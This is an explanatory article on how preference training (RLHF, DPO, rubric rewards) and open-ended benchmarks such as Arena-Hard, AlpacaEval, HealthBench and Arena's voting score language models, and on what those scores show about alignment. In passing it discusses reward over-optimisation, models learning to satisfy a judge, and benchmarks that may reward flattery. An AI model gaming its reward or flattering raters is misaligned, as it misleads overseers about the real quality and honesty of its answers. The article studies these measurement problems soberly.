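# Open-ended generation benchmarks for language models trained on human preferences, and what they show about alignment

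## Preference training and the problem of scoring open-ended answers

Open-ended generation means producing text for a prompt that has many acceptable answers and no answer key, such as a request for advice, an explanation, fiction or a difficult email. People constantly ask language models for such text, and developers train the models for it partly on human preferences, which are records of which answer a person liked better. Benchmarks for open-ended generation use the same kind of judgement. Several models answer the same prompts, and people, or another language model in their place, pick the better answer. The resulting scores cover only part of alignment, though researchers and companies often present them as measures of it. In its full sense, alignment means acting as the people concerned intend, honestly and without serious harm, including when nobody is checking.

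### Two good answers and no key

A user might ask a model, "A colleague keeps taking credit for my work. What should I do?" One model might reply, "Talk to your colleague in private first. Give one recent example and ask for credit next time." Another might reply, "Start sending your manager a short weekly note on what you finished. The record will settle most disputes before they start." Both answers are sensible. Which is better depends on the colleague, the manager and how long the trouble has lasted, but the prompt doesn't include those details.

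Exact matching gives an answer one point if it is identical to the key and zero otherwise. A and B both score zero, as would almost any good answer a person could write. The method works well for arithmetic, and most benchmarks have relied on it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024 and found exact matching, alone or with other metrics, in 81.3% of them and human ratings in 13.0%.

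Word-overlap metrics give credit for partial matches. ROUGE, which was developed for summaries, measures how much of a reference answer appears in the model's answer. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Suppose an annotator has written this reference: "Speak to your colleague in private and describe one recent example calmly." Nine of its twelve words occur in A, which scores 0.75. Only "your" occurs in B, which scores 0.08. The gap comes from the annotator's choice of reference, and a reference about keeping records would have reversed it. The terrible advice "Speak to your colleague in public and describe one recent example angrily" shares ten of the twelve words and scores 0.83, higher than both. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, instead measures the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference. On single words, it ranks the three answers in the same order.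 Counting longer runs of words doesn't fix either metric here, because the terrible answer also shares long runs with the reference.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to score highly on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 5, and the share of test prompts earning a 4 or 5 fell from 53% before this training to 41% after it. The damage is less certain than these grades suggest, because when four of the researchers graded a smaller sample by hand, the ROUGE-trained model came out slightly ahead of the original, 42% to 38%. But the same small model reached 51% in the hand grading when it was trained on a scorer fitted to human ratings. ROUGE-L changed by only about 0.05 during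 training, which fits the idea that it hardly separates good answers from bad ones.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Nobody can write a complete answer key for the colleague prompt, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text.

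In the supervised stage of training, about 40 contractors wrote good answers by hand, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Every pair in a ranking counts as one comparison, so nine answers yield 36.

A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is a language model with a changed last layer, so that its output for a prompt and an answer is a single number, r. To get from numbers to choices, RLHF usually borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference in strengths:

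P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will pick A 69 times in 100. If the next rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and the scores shift only a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17, and training pushes the scores in B's favour a bit more than twice as strongly.

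A reward means something only relative to the reward for another answer to the same prompt, since adding 10 to both would change nothing. A gap of 0.8 between the two corresponds to a 69–31 split among raters, but it doesn't show why the minority disagreed or whether the majority had a good reason for its choice. Splits of that size are ordinary (OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time).

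Finally the language model trains against the reward model. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the model can drift into text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. This is one route to reward over-optimisation, in which the stand-in for quality keeps rising while real quality falls. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises the average of

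r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

The constant β sets the price of drift, and its effect is larger than one might guess. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work from the ideal solution to this problem, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Say A and B were equally likely at the start, and keep the reward gap of 0.8. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 2.2 times as often as B, the same odds at which raters chose it. With β = 0.1, it gives A nearly 3,000 times as often. A taste that almost a third of raters did not share has turned into something close to a rule. (Real training runs only approximate the ideal solution, but they head in that direction.)

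Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. Read backwards, the same formula expresses an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses nothing but differences between rewards, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

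loss = −ln σ(β ln(new / starting, for the chosen answer) − β ln(new / starting, for the rejected answer))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model and without generating fresh answers during training. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption used in reward modelling, so it also doesn't account for why a person preferred one answer to another.

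### Rubrics and checkable answers

In 2025 and 2026, developers have supplemented preference data with other rewards. When a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical result or code that must pass tests, they reward correctness directly. For open-ended prompts, many now use a rubric. A rubric lists explicit criteria for one prompt, and an answer meets or fails each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A checkable reward is the special case with a single criterion, correctness.

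A rubric for the colleague prompt might contain "suggests raising it privately" (essential, weight 1.0), "suggests keeping a record" (important, 0.7) and "offers wording to use" (optional, 0.3). A meets only the first criterion and earns 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. B meets only the second and earns 0.7, or 0.35. The rubric shows where the difference came from, which a reward model's single number does not. But A ranks above B only because someone decided that a private talk matters more than a written record.

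Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions of the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the best one, a judge model (a language model prompted to score answers in place of a human) used the whole checklist to give one overall rating. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. A gain of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, suggests that the improvement isn't entirely specific to the judge.

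*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training a large model without a conventional reward model. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. The language model itself grades the others, after training on rubric-guided data and a small set of human annotations. A recent model's gains in human preference on benchmarks may therefore owe little to preference data. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant approach to alignment with human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a weakness of rubrics, which is that they depend strongly on the quality of whatever checks the criteria.

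### How rater preference became the yardstick

To measure whether their training had worked, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used contractors' preferences as their main metric. They reported win rates, the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's answer to a comparison model's. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT on 85% of prompts (±3 points), and on 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

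The study also gave a reason to distrust tests with answer keys. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, while classification and question answering, the most common tasks in public test sets, made up about 18%. When the team trained GPT-3 on two large collections of such public tasks, raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. All these models are long obsolete, but researchers still use human preference as a measure. For instance, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) proposes an automatic test of alignment and assesses it by how well it agrees with the rankings of Arena, a public website (launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena) where visitors vote between two models' answers.

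### Three claims in one word

Liu and colleagues define alignment as a general ability to follow instructions and give helpful, high-quality answers. This is close to saying that raters prefer the answers, so a win rate measures it fairly directly, though only for the raters whose preferences were used. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who were paid for the work and followed OpenAI's written instructions.

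But people who call a model "more aligned" often mean that its answers are helpful, honest and harmless. InstructGPT's makers adopted this standard too, and their results show that a model raters prefer does not always do better on it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most InstructGPT models beat GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though raters preferred its answers to those of a model over a hundred times larger. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, their outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's.

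Preference scores also depend partly on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers differently under the two sets of instructions. The researchers also could not measure honesty in the strict sense, which requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. They had no access to a model's beliefs, so they checked whether its statements were true.

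A much stronger claim is that the system behaves well when nobody is watching, or when it acts on its own by running code, sending messages or pursuing a goal over many steps. Votes between two answers do not test this, and even safety tests seldom do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed use isolated, single-turn exchanges. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and avoidance of deception, and finds that they tend to rise and fall together across models, which may reflect a common factor. If that holds up, a few good tests of conduct might stand in for many, but a separate study would have to show that rater preference varies with these behaviours too.

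### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long ago when testing personality, which can't be measured directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For a benchmark, construct validity concerns which claim the score supports. Bean and colleagues found that just over half of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of it. When benchmarks did include a definition of what they measured, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as one example.

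*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on two checks that Cronbach and Meehl described in 1955. Scores should agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). If a rising win rate is evidence of honesty, models with higher win rates should also do better on separate tests of honesty, and win rate should correlate more strongly with those tests than with, for example, general ability or answer length. The second check is harder to pass. *Pressure Reveals Character* notes earlier findings that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, closely track general capability. Even InstructGPT's truthfulness result is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

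Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that model scores, however well they correlate with one another, can't establish how a deployed system will behave, because that also depends on the software around the model (prompts, memory, tools) and on the setting. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One returns the model's first reply to a question about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about current medications and allergies before answering. Any score of the bare model is the same for both, yet the second is plainly safer to use. They grant that such scores remain useful for what they measure, but their argument means that a claim about a product needs evidence from that product.

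By these standards, the 85% result from 2022 strongly supports the narrow claim that contractors hired and instructed in the way OpenAI did preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The claim that the model is more honest also depends on the truthfulness and fabrication results, which have exceptions. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how the model would behave when it had tools and nobody was watching.

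## Choosing a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat its test of InstructGPT, which relied on the company's own prompts and contractors. A benchmark with a fixed set of prompts avoids this problem because everyone runs the same prompts through the model they want to test and uses the same judge model to evaluate the answers. Often the judge compares them with answers from a baseline model, which stays the same for every model tested. A full run can cost as little as $10.

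A fixed benchmark is convenient, but its designers chose the prompts, the judge and the baseline in advance, and changing any of them can change a score a good deal.

### Where the prompts come from

MT-Bench is the oldest of these benchmarks still in use. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and released it alongside the voting site. They wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, coding and mathematics, and gave each question a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the usual version, GPT-4 grades each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a model's score is its average over the 160 answers. The method is simple because it needs no baseline, but Zheng and colleagues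 warned that the grades may miss subtle differences between two models and may shift when the judge model changes.

AlpacaEval 2 compares two answers instead of grading one. Its 805 instructions resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also acts as the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). It receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 on three prompts would give 70%. A model compared with itself gets 50%. Most papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written equally long answers.

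Many of AlpacaEval's instructions are easy (about 20 of them ask for recipes), and easy prompts do little to separate good models. Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard to fix this (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena visitors, dropped duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five. Finally, they picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

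The filter worked well when Li and colleagues applied it to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The ranking of models on 250 filtered prompts was close to that of Arena's voters (a rank correlation of 91.5%), while for 250 random prompts the correlation was only 45.5%. But the filter also affects which topics the benchmark covers. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. The filter would probably also have removed the question about a colleague who takes credit for other people's work, since it needs no technical accuracy and little domain knowledge. Readers interested in everyday advice should therefore check what the filter removes before relying on the leaderboard.

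The main part of the second version, Arena-Hard v2, is even narrower. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts among the 500 hard prompts. A separate set of 250 creative-writing prompts has its own baseline and leaderboard.

*WildBench* (2024) also draws on real users but aims for variety. People reviewed all 1,024 tasks by hand, and many tasks carry several constraints at once. Each task comes with a short checklist of questions for the judge model to consider before forming an overall opinion, but the score is not a tally of the answers. An evaluator can have the judge grade each response from 1 to 10 or compare it with responses from three fixed baseline models of different strength. In the comparison, a clear win earns one point, a slight win earns half a point, a tie earns nothing, and losses subtract the same amounts.

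### Rubrics for medicine, taste for fiction

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, calculates its score by adding up points from a checklist. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the roughly 48,600 criteria used to grade the answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can gain points for being useful and lose them for being harmful. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion separately as met or not met.

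This only works if GPT-4.1 applies the criteria roughly as physicians do. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with physicians' decisions on a shared sample and reported a macro F1 of 0.71, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. Physicians also disagree with one another, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. The limited agreement therefore seems to come at least partly from criteria that two competent readers could interpret differently.

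For fiction, training papers most readily use Creative Writing v3, part of a suite called EQ-Bench. It has only 32 prompts, chosen to be difficult for models (humour, romance, unusual points of view). A Claude Sonnet model judges the responses, producing either a rubric score or an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses against other models.

The reliability of that judge is a fair concern. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where readers vote on them, and tested whether judge models preferred the story with more votes. The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of quality, as Fein and colleagues concede, so some of the disagreement may be due to the votes rather than the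 model. Still, a small gain on 32 prompts under such a judge is weak evidence that people would enjoy the stories more.

The table compares the benchmarks. The dollar figures are from Li and colleagues and reflect 2024 prices. The number of judge calls is a better guide to cost today because it doesn't change with prices.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Judge | Baseline | Output | Judge calls per model |
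|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn dialogues | GPT-4 | none | average grade, 1 to 10 | 160 ($10) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, raw or length-controlled | 805 ($10) |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard prompts | GPT-4 Turbo | an early GPT-4 | win rate | 1,000 ($20) |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 hard, 250 creative | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | one win rate per set | 1,500 |
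| WildBench | 1,024 user tasks | GPT-4 Turbo | none, or three models | grade, or average reward | 1,024 or 3,072 |
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | GPT-4.1 | none | share of rubric points | about 48,600 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 32 story prompts | Claude Sonnet | none, or other models | rubric score or Elo | 32 or more |

### One prompt through both kinds of scoring

In an invented example, the prompt is "I twisted my ankle yesterday and it's badly swollen. Do I need an X-ray?" The model under test answers, "Rest it, ice it and keep it raised. If you can't take four steps on it, get an X-ray today." The baseline model answers, "It's most likely a sprain, so you don't need an X-ray. Rest it and ice it."

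Arena-Hard gives the judge the prompt and both answers without the models' names. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a preference-training paper, reproduces the instructions. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers with it and corrects any mistakes. It then considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and whether creativity matters for the prompt. It ends with one of five verdicts, from "first answer much better" through a tie to "second answer much better". The judge repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, because judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position.

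On Arena-Hard, a model earns three wins when the judge strongly prefers its answer, one when the judge slightly prefers it, and half a win for a tie. Losses carry the same weights. If the judge strongly prefers the tested model's answer when the two answers are shown in one order, and slightly prefers it in the other, the prompt adds four wins and no losses.

Judging the other 499 prompts the same way brings the total to 1,000 verdicts. Suppose these are 100 strong wins, 300 slight wins, 200 ties, 250 slight losses and 150 strong losses. Without weights, the model would score exactly 50%. With them, the wins are 300 + 300 + 100 = 700 and the losses 450 + 250 + 100 = 800, so the score is 700 out of 1,500, or 46.7%. The weighted score is lower because the model has more strong losses than strong wins.

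Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts on all the language models. This affects the scores only if the evaluator adds terms for length and formatting. Without them, each language model's fitted strength just reproduces its share of wins, because it has been compared only with the baseline. The evaluator can get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the verdicts and recomputing the score.

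Now let HealthBench's method loose on the same answer. A physician might have written these criteria (again invented):

- recommends an X-ray if the person can't take four steps (+8)
- recommends an X-ray if pressing on the ankle bones hurts (+6)
- recommends rest and ice (+3)
- rules out an X-ray without considering either sign (−7)

An answer can earn at most 17 points. The tested model's answer meets the criteria worth 8 and 3 points, so it scores 11/17, or 0.65. The baseline's answer earns 3 points and loses 7, so it scores −4/17, or −0.24. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and reports a negative average as zero.

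Suppose the evaluator swaps in a stronger baseline whose answer mentions both the four steps and the sore bones. The judge now calls a tie in one order and a slight loss in the other, so the tested model's result on this prompt drops from 100% to 25%. Its rubric score is still 0.65, because the rubric doesn't compare it with other answers. But an answer gets no rubric credit for anything the physician didn't think of. A pairwise judge could have rewarded the answer for also explaining how to strap the ankle.

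The judge's verdict on a single prompt can also change when the judge is rerun. Yorke ran Arena-Hard v2's GPT-4.1 judge three times in one day on the same fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini. The overall score hardly changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale of 0 to 100), but between any two runs, the verdict changed between win, loss and tie on about 21% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 against, so most of the changes cancelled out. Yorke had picked two closely matched models, so many verdicts were close, and a less evenly matched pair should give more stable results. Even so, a one-point change in the overall score was enough to move GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place among 28 models.

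### Validation against Arena

Designers mostly defend these benchmarks by comparing them with Arena. They rank the same models by benchmark score and by Arena's votes, then report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

A benchmark can have a high correlation and still fail to separate most models. In April 2024, Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 models, and all three had high correlations: 93.2% for Arena-Hard, 91.9% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 89.9% for MT-Bench. They also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Of the 190 possible pairs, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%) and MT-Bench separated 43 (22.6%). MT-Bench put the models in roughly the right order, but for most pairs the order could have been due to chance. That makes it nearly useless for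 comparing two versions of the same model, which is what someone tuning a training run wants to do.

A benchmark can confidently separate two models but rank them in the wrong order, so the team also computed a Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better). Arena-Hard scored 0.069, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11. AlpacaEval had confidently separated 83.2% of the pairs, but presumably ranked some of them in the wrong order.

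The best-known figure for Arena-Hard is its 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. Li and colleagues obtained it by removing the effect of style from both rankings and using only Arena's votes on hard English prompts. It belongs to the first version of the benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and an early GPT-4 as baseline. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on a new training method, cites the same figure for an evaluation on the creative-writing prompts of version 2, with GPT-4o as judge and OpenAI's o1 as baseline. The figure doesn't apply to that evaluation, because the prompts, judge and baseline are all different. The evaluation may be good, but it has not yet been validated.

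A benchmark's correlation with human rankings can also weaken over time. In their 2025 study introducing AlignEval, Liu and colleagues compared the established benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April of that year. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.905. AlpacaEval's was 0.761 for the raw win rate and 0.746 for the length-controlled win rate. The length-controlled correlation had been 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues introduced that measure. Some placings look odd. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18th in Arena, had a lower length-controlled win rate than Mistral Small, which was 71st. Liu and colleagues suspect that the newer models are harder to tell apart.

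The paper's results support this. The 23 models range from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a benchmark can get a high correlation just by ranking the big models above the small ones. When recomputed from those results for only the ten models that Arena ranked highest, Arena-Hard's correlation falls from 0.905 to about 0.34. For its style-controlled scores, the correlation among those ten is close to zero. These figures are rough because they cover only ten models, but an evaluator comparing strong models shouldn't rely on the 0.905.

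AlignEval is unusual in that it only tests how well a model judges answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rank 15 models twice, once by the quality of their answers and once by how well they picked the better of two answers. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the two rankings correlated at 0.79 when all comparisons were included, and at 0.97 after they dropped the roughly half in which GPT-4o's preference changed when the answers swapped places. If models that write better answers are also better judges, it should be enough to test a model as a judge. AlignEval therefore gives the model 2,671 pairs of answers and measures how well its choices match those of GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing another model requires no new judgments from either of them, so it incurs no judge fees.

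AlignEval's correlation with Arena was 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's, a little below Arena-Hard's and well above AlpacaEval's. IFEval had the highest correlation of any single benchmark in the comparison, at 0.919. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and it involves no judgement of quality. Averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946, the same as for Arena-Hard and IFEval together.

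All of this relies on Arena's ranking as the gold standard for alignment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a true one, because its data collection is opaque and it may be biased. They used it because nothing better exists and everyone else does the same. That is reasonable for a study of whether cheap tests predict votes, but "alignment" here means whatever makes Arena's visitors vote for an answer. If the visitors reward flattery, a benchmark that also rewards it will correlate better with Arena than one that doesn't, and so will seem better validated. IFEval, which tests whether models obey formatting rules, predicts the ranking as well as any judge of quality does. The most likely explanation is that all these tests largely measure how capable a model is. This is the discriminant-validity problem again, and a correlation with Arena can't resolve it.

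### Why an old baseline wears out

A win rate stops being informative well before it reaches 100%. If a new model has twice its predecessor's odds of beating the baseline, and the predecessor won 50% of the time, the new model wins 67%. On 500 prompts, that is a gap of 83 prompts, more than five times the typical chance variation in such a gap. If the predecessor won 98% of the time, doubling its odds from 49:1 to 98:1 raises the win rate to 99%. The improvement in odds is the same, but the gap is only five prompts, about 1.3 times the chance variation.

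Mistakes by the judge make the problem worse. If the judge wrongly favours the baseline on 2% of prompts, even a perfect model can score only 98%, and the differences between the top models' scores mostly reflect which models the judge happened to misjudge.

A stronger baseline leaves more room for scores to rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a style-controlled score of 83.2% on the original Arena-Hard, according to the AlignEval study. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives it 27.4% on the hard prompts of version 2, where the baseline is o3-mini. The prompts and the judge changed as well, so the baseline doesn't account for the whole drop. But on the same leaderboard, OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scores 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing. That leaves about 13 and 8 points for all the stronger models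 released since then. For the best models of late 2026, version 2 has about as little room left as version 1 had when its designers replaced it.

Once the baseline changes, old scores can't be compared with new ones. Evaluators can rescore the old answers against the new baseline, but only if they kept them.

### Who still reports what

Researchers working on preference training have been slow to adopt newer benchmarks. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, tested their method on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, all from 2024 or earlier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Creative Writing v3. In 2026, *SP^2DPO* used Arena-Hard, and *SPARD* used Arena-Hard v2 and Creative Writing v3. Work on rubric rewards, such as Gunjal and colleagues', has brought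 HealthBench into this literature.

Using the old benchmarks is still reasonable for much of this research, which starts from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that find the old baselines hard to beat. In the AlignEval study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a win rate of only 28.7% on Arena-Hard and 23.9% on AlpacaEval, which leaves plenty of room to improve. Researchers also need to compare their results with those in earlier papers.

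Two results under the same benchmark name aren't necessarily comparable. Version 2 of Arena-Hard has two approved judges. Its code uses GPT-4.1 by default, while its documentation, as Yorke notes, lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. *SPARD* used neither judge. Descriptions of the benchmark also vary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes its 750 prompts as evenly split between technical and creative tasks, but the split is two to one.

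Frontier laboratories have less use for these tests because their models beat the baselines too easily. OpenAI has turned to its own benchmarks, including HealthBench and GDPval. In GDPval, from 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work on a realistic task from their occupation with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. This is still a preference test, but the raters are better qualified and the human baseline doesn't go out of date so quickly. Alibaba's Qwen team, however, continued to report Arena-Hard v2 and Creative Writing v3 results for its 2025 models.

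### Matching the benchmark to the question

The most sensitive way to test whether a training run improved a model is to compare it directly with the version from before the run, without using a leaderboard. The comparison should use a few hundred demanding prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders. The win rate then starts near 50%, so a ceiling isn't a concern. Arena-Hard's prompts suit this test if the model will do technical work. An inexpensive judge can be enough. In the AlignEval study, GPT-4o with a short instruction and no written reasoning matched Arena's ranking about as well as the official setup did (0.911 against 0.905), for $2 instead of $20.

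It is hard to compare a method with published ones without using the older benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and the first Arena-Hard have the most published results, but the comparison is useful only if the judge, baseline and version are the same and the models are small enough to lose to the baseline fairly often. MT-Bench includes a second turn, unlike the other two, but it separates models so poorly that a small gain means very little.

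For a product that handles many kinds of requests, WildBench is closer to real use than either version of Arena-Hard, and a sample of the product's own traffic is closer still. A company that wants to predict its model's Arena rank would do best with Arena-Hard v2 in its official configuration plus IFEval, though the prediction may be weak among the top models.

HealthBench is the natural choice for medical advice. Its score doesn't depend on comparison with another model, and evaluators can see which criteria an answer missed. It needs far more judge calls than the other benchmarks, but evaluators can run it on a subset of the prompts. In other specialist fields, a rubric written by people who know the work is probably more useful than any general benchmark, even if it covers only fifty prompts. For fiction, Creative Writing v3 is an inexpensive first test, but a developer who wants to claim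 that readers prefer its model's stories should test that with readers.

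## Collecting and counting human votes

Designers of fixed benchmarks check their rankings against Arena's, so any weakness in Arena's votes carries over to those benchmarks. (The site went by Chatbot Arena until 2024 and by LMArena until January 2026, and older papers use those names.)

### One battle

Suppose a visitor asks Arena about a colleague who keeps taking credit for their work. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". One suggests a private talk, the other a weekly note to the manager. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting for one of them, calling a tie, or choosing "both are bad". Arena reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison instead of a grade because it is hard to get so many different people to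 use one grading scale.

Since May 2025, visitors have been able to ask a follow-up after voting. Arena then draws two new models and gives each the winning answer as part of the conversation. LMArena (2025) analysed votes from April to July of that year and found that about 70% were the first in their session. Also counting the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did better in later rounds if the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model. A score therefore depends partly on how well a model continues a conversation that another model began.

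In March 2026, Arena also began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

LMArena excludes some votes from its leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it keeps only a limited number of copies of the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%) and, since September 2025, voters whose choices look arbitrary. Such voters are hard to detect. When Chiang and colleagues tested an early detector on 25 suspicious users and 25 normal ones, it caught only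 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

### From votes to a score

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, as reward modelling does, but publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

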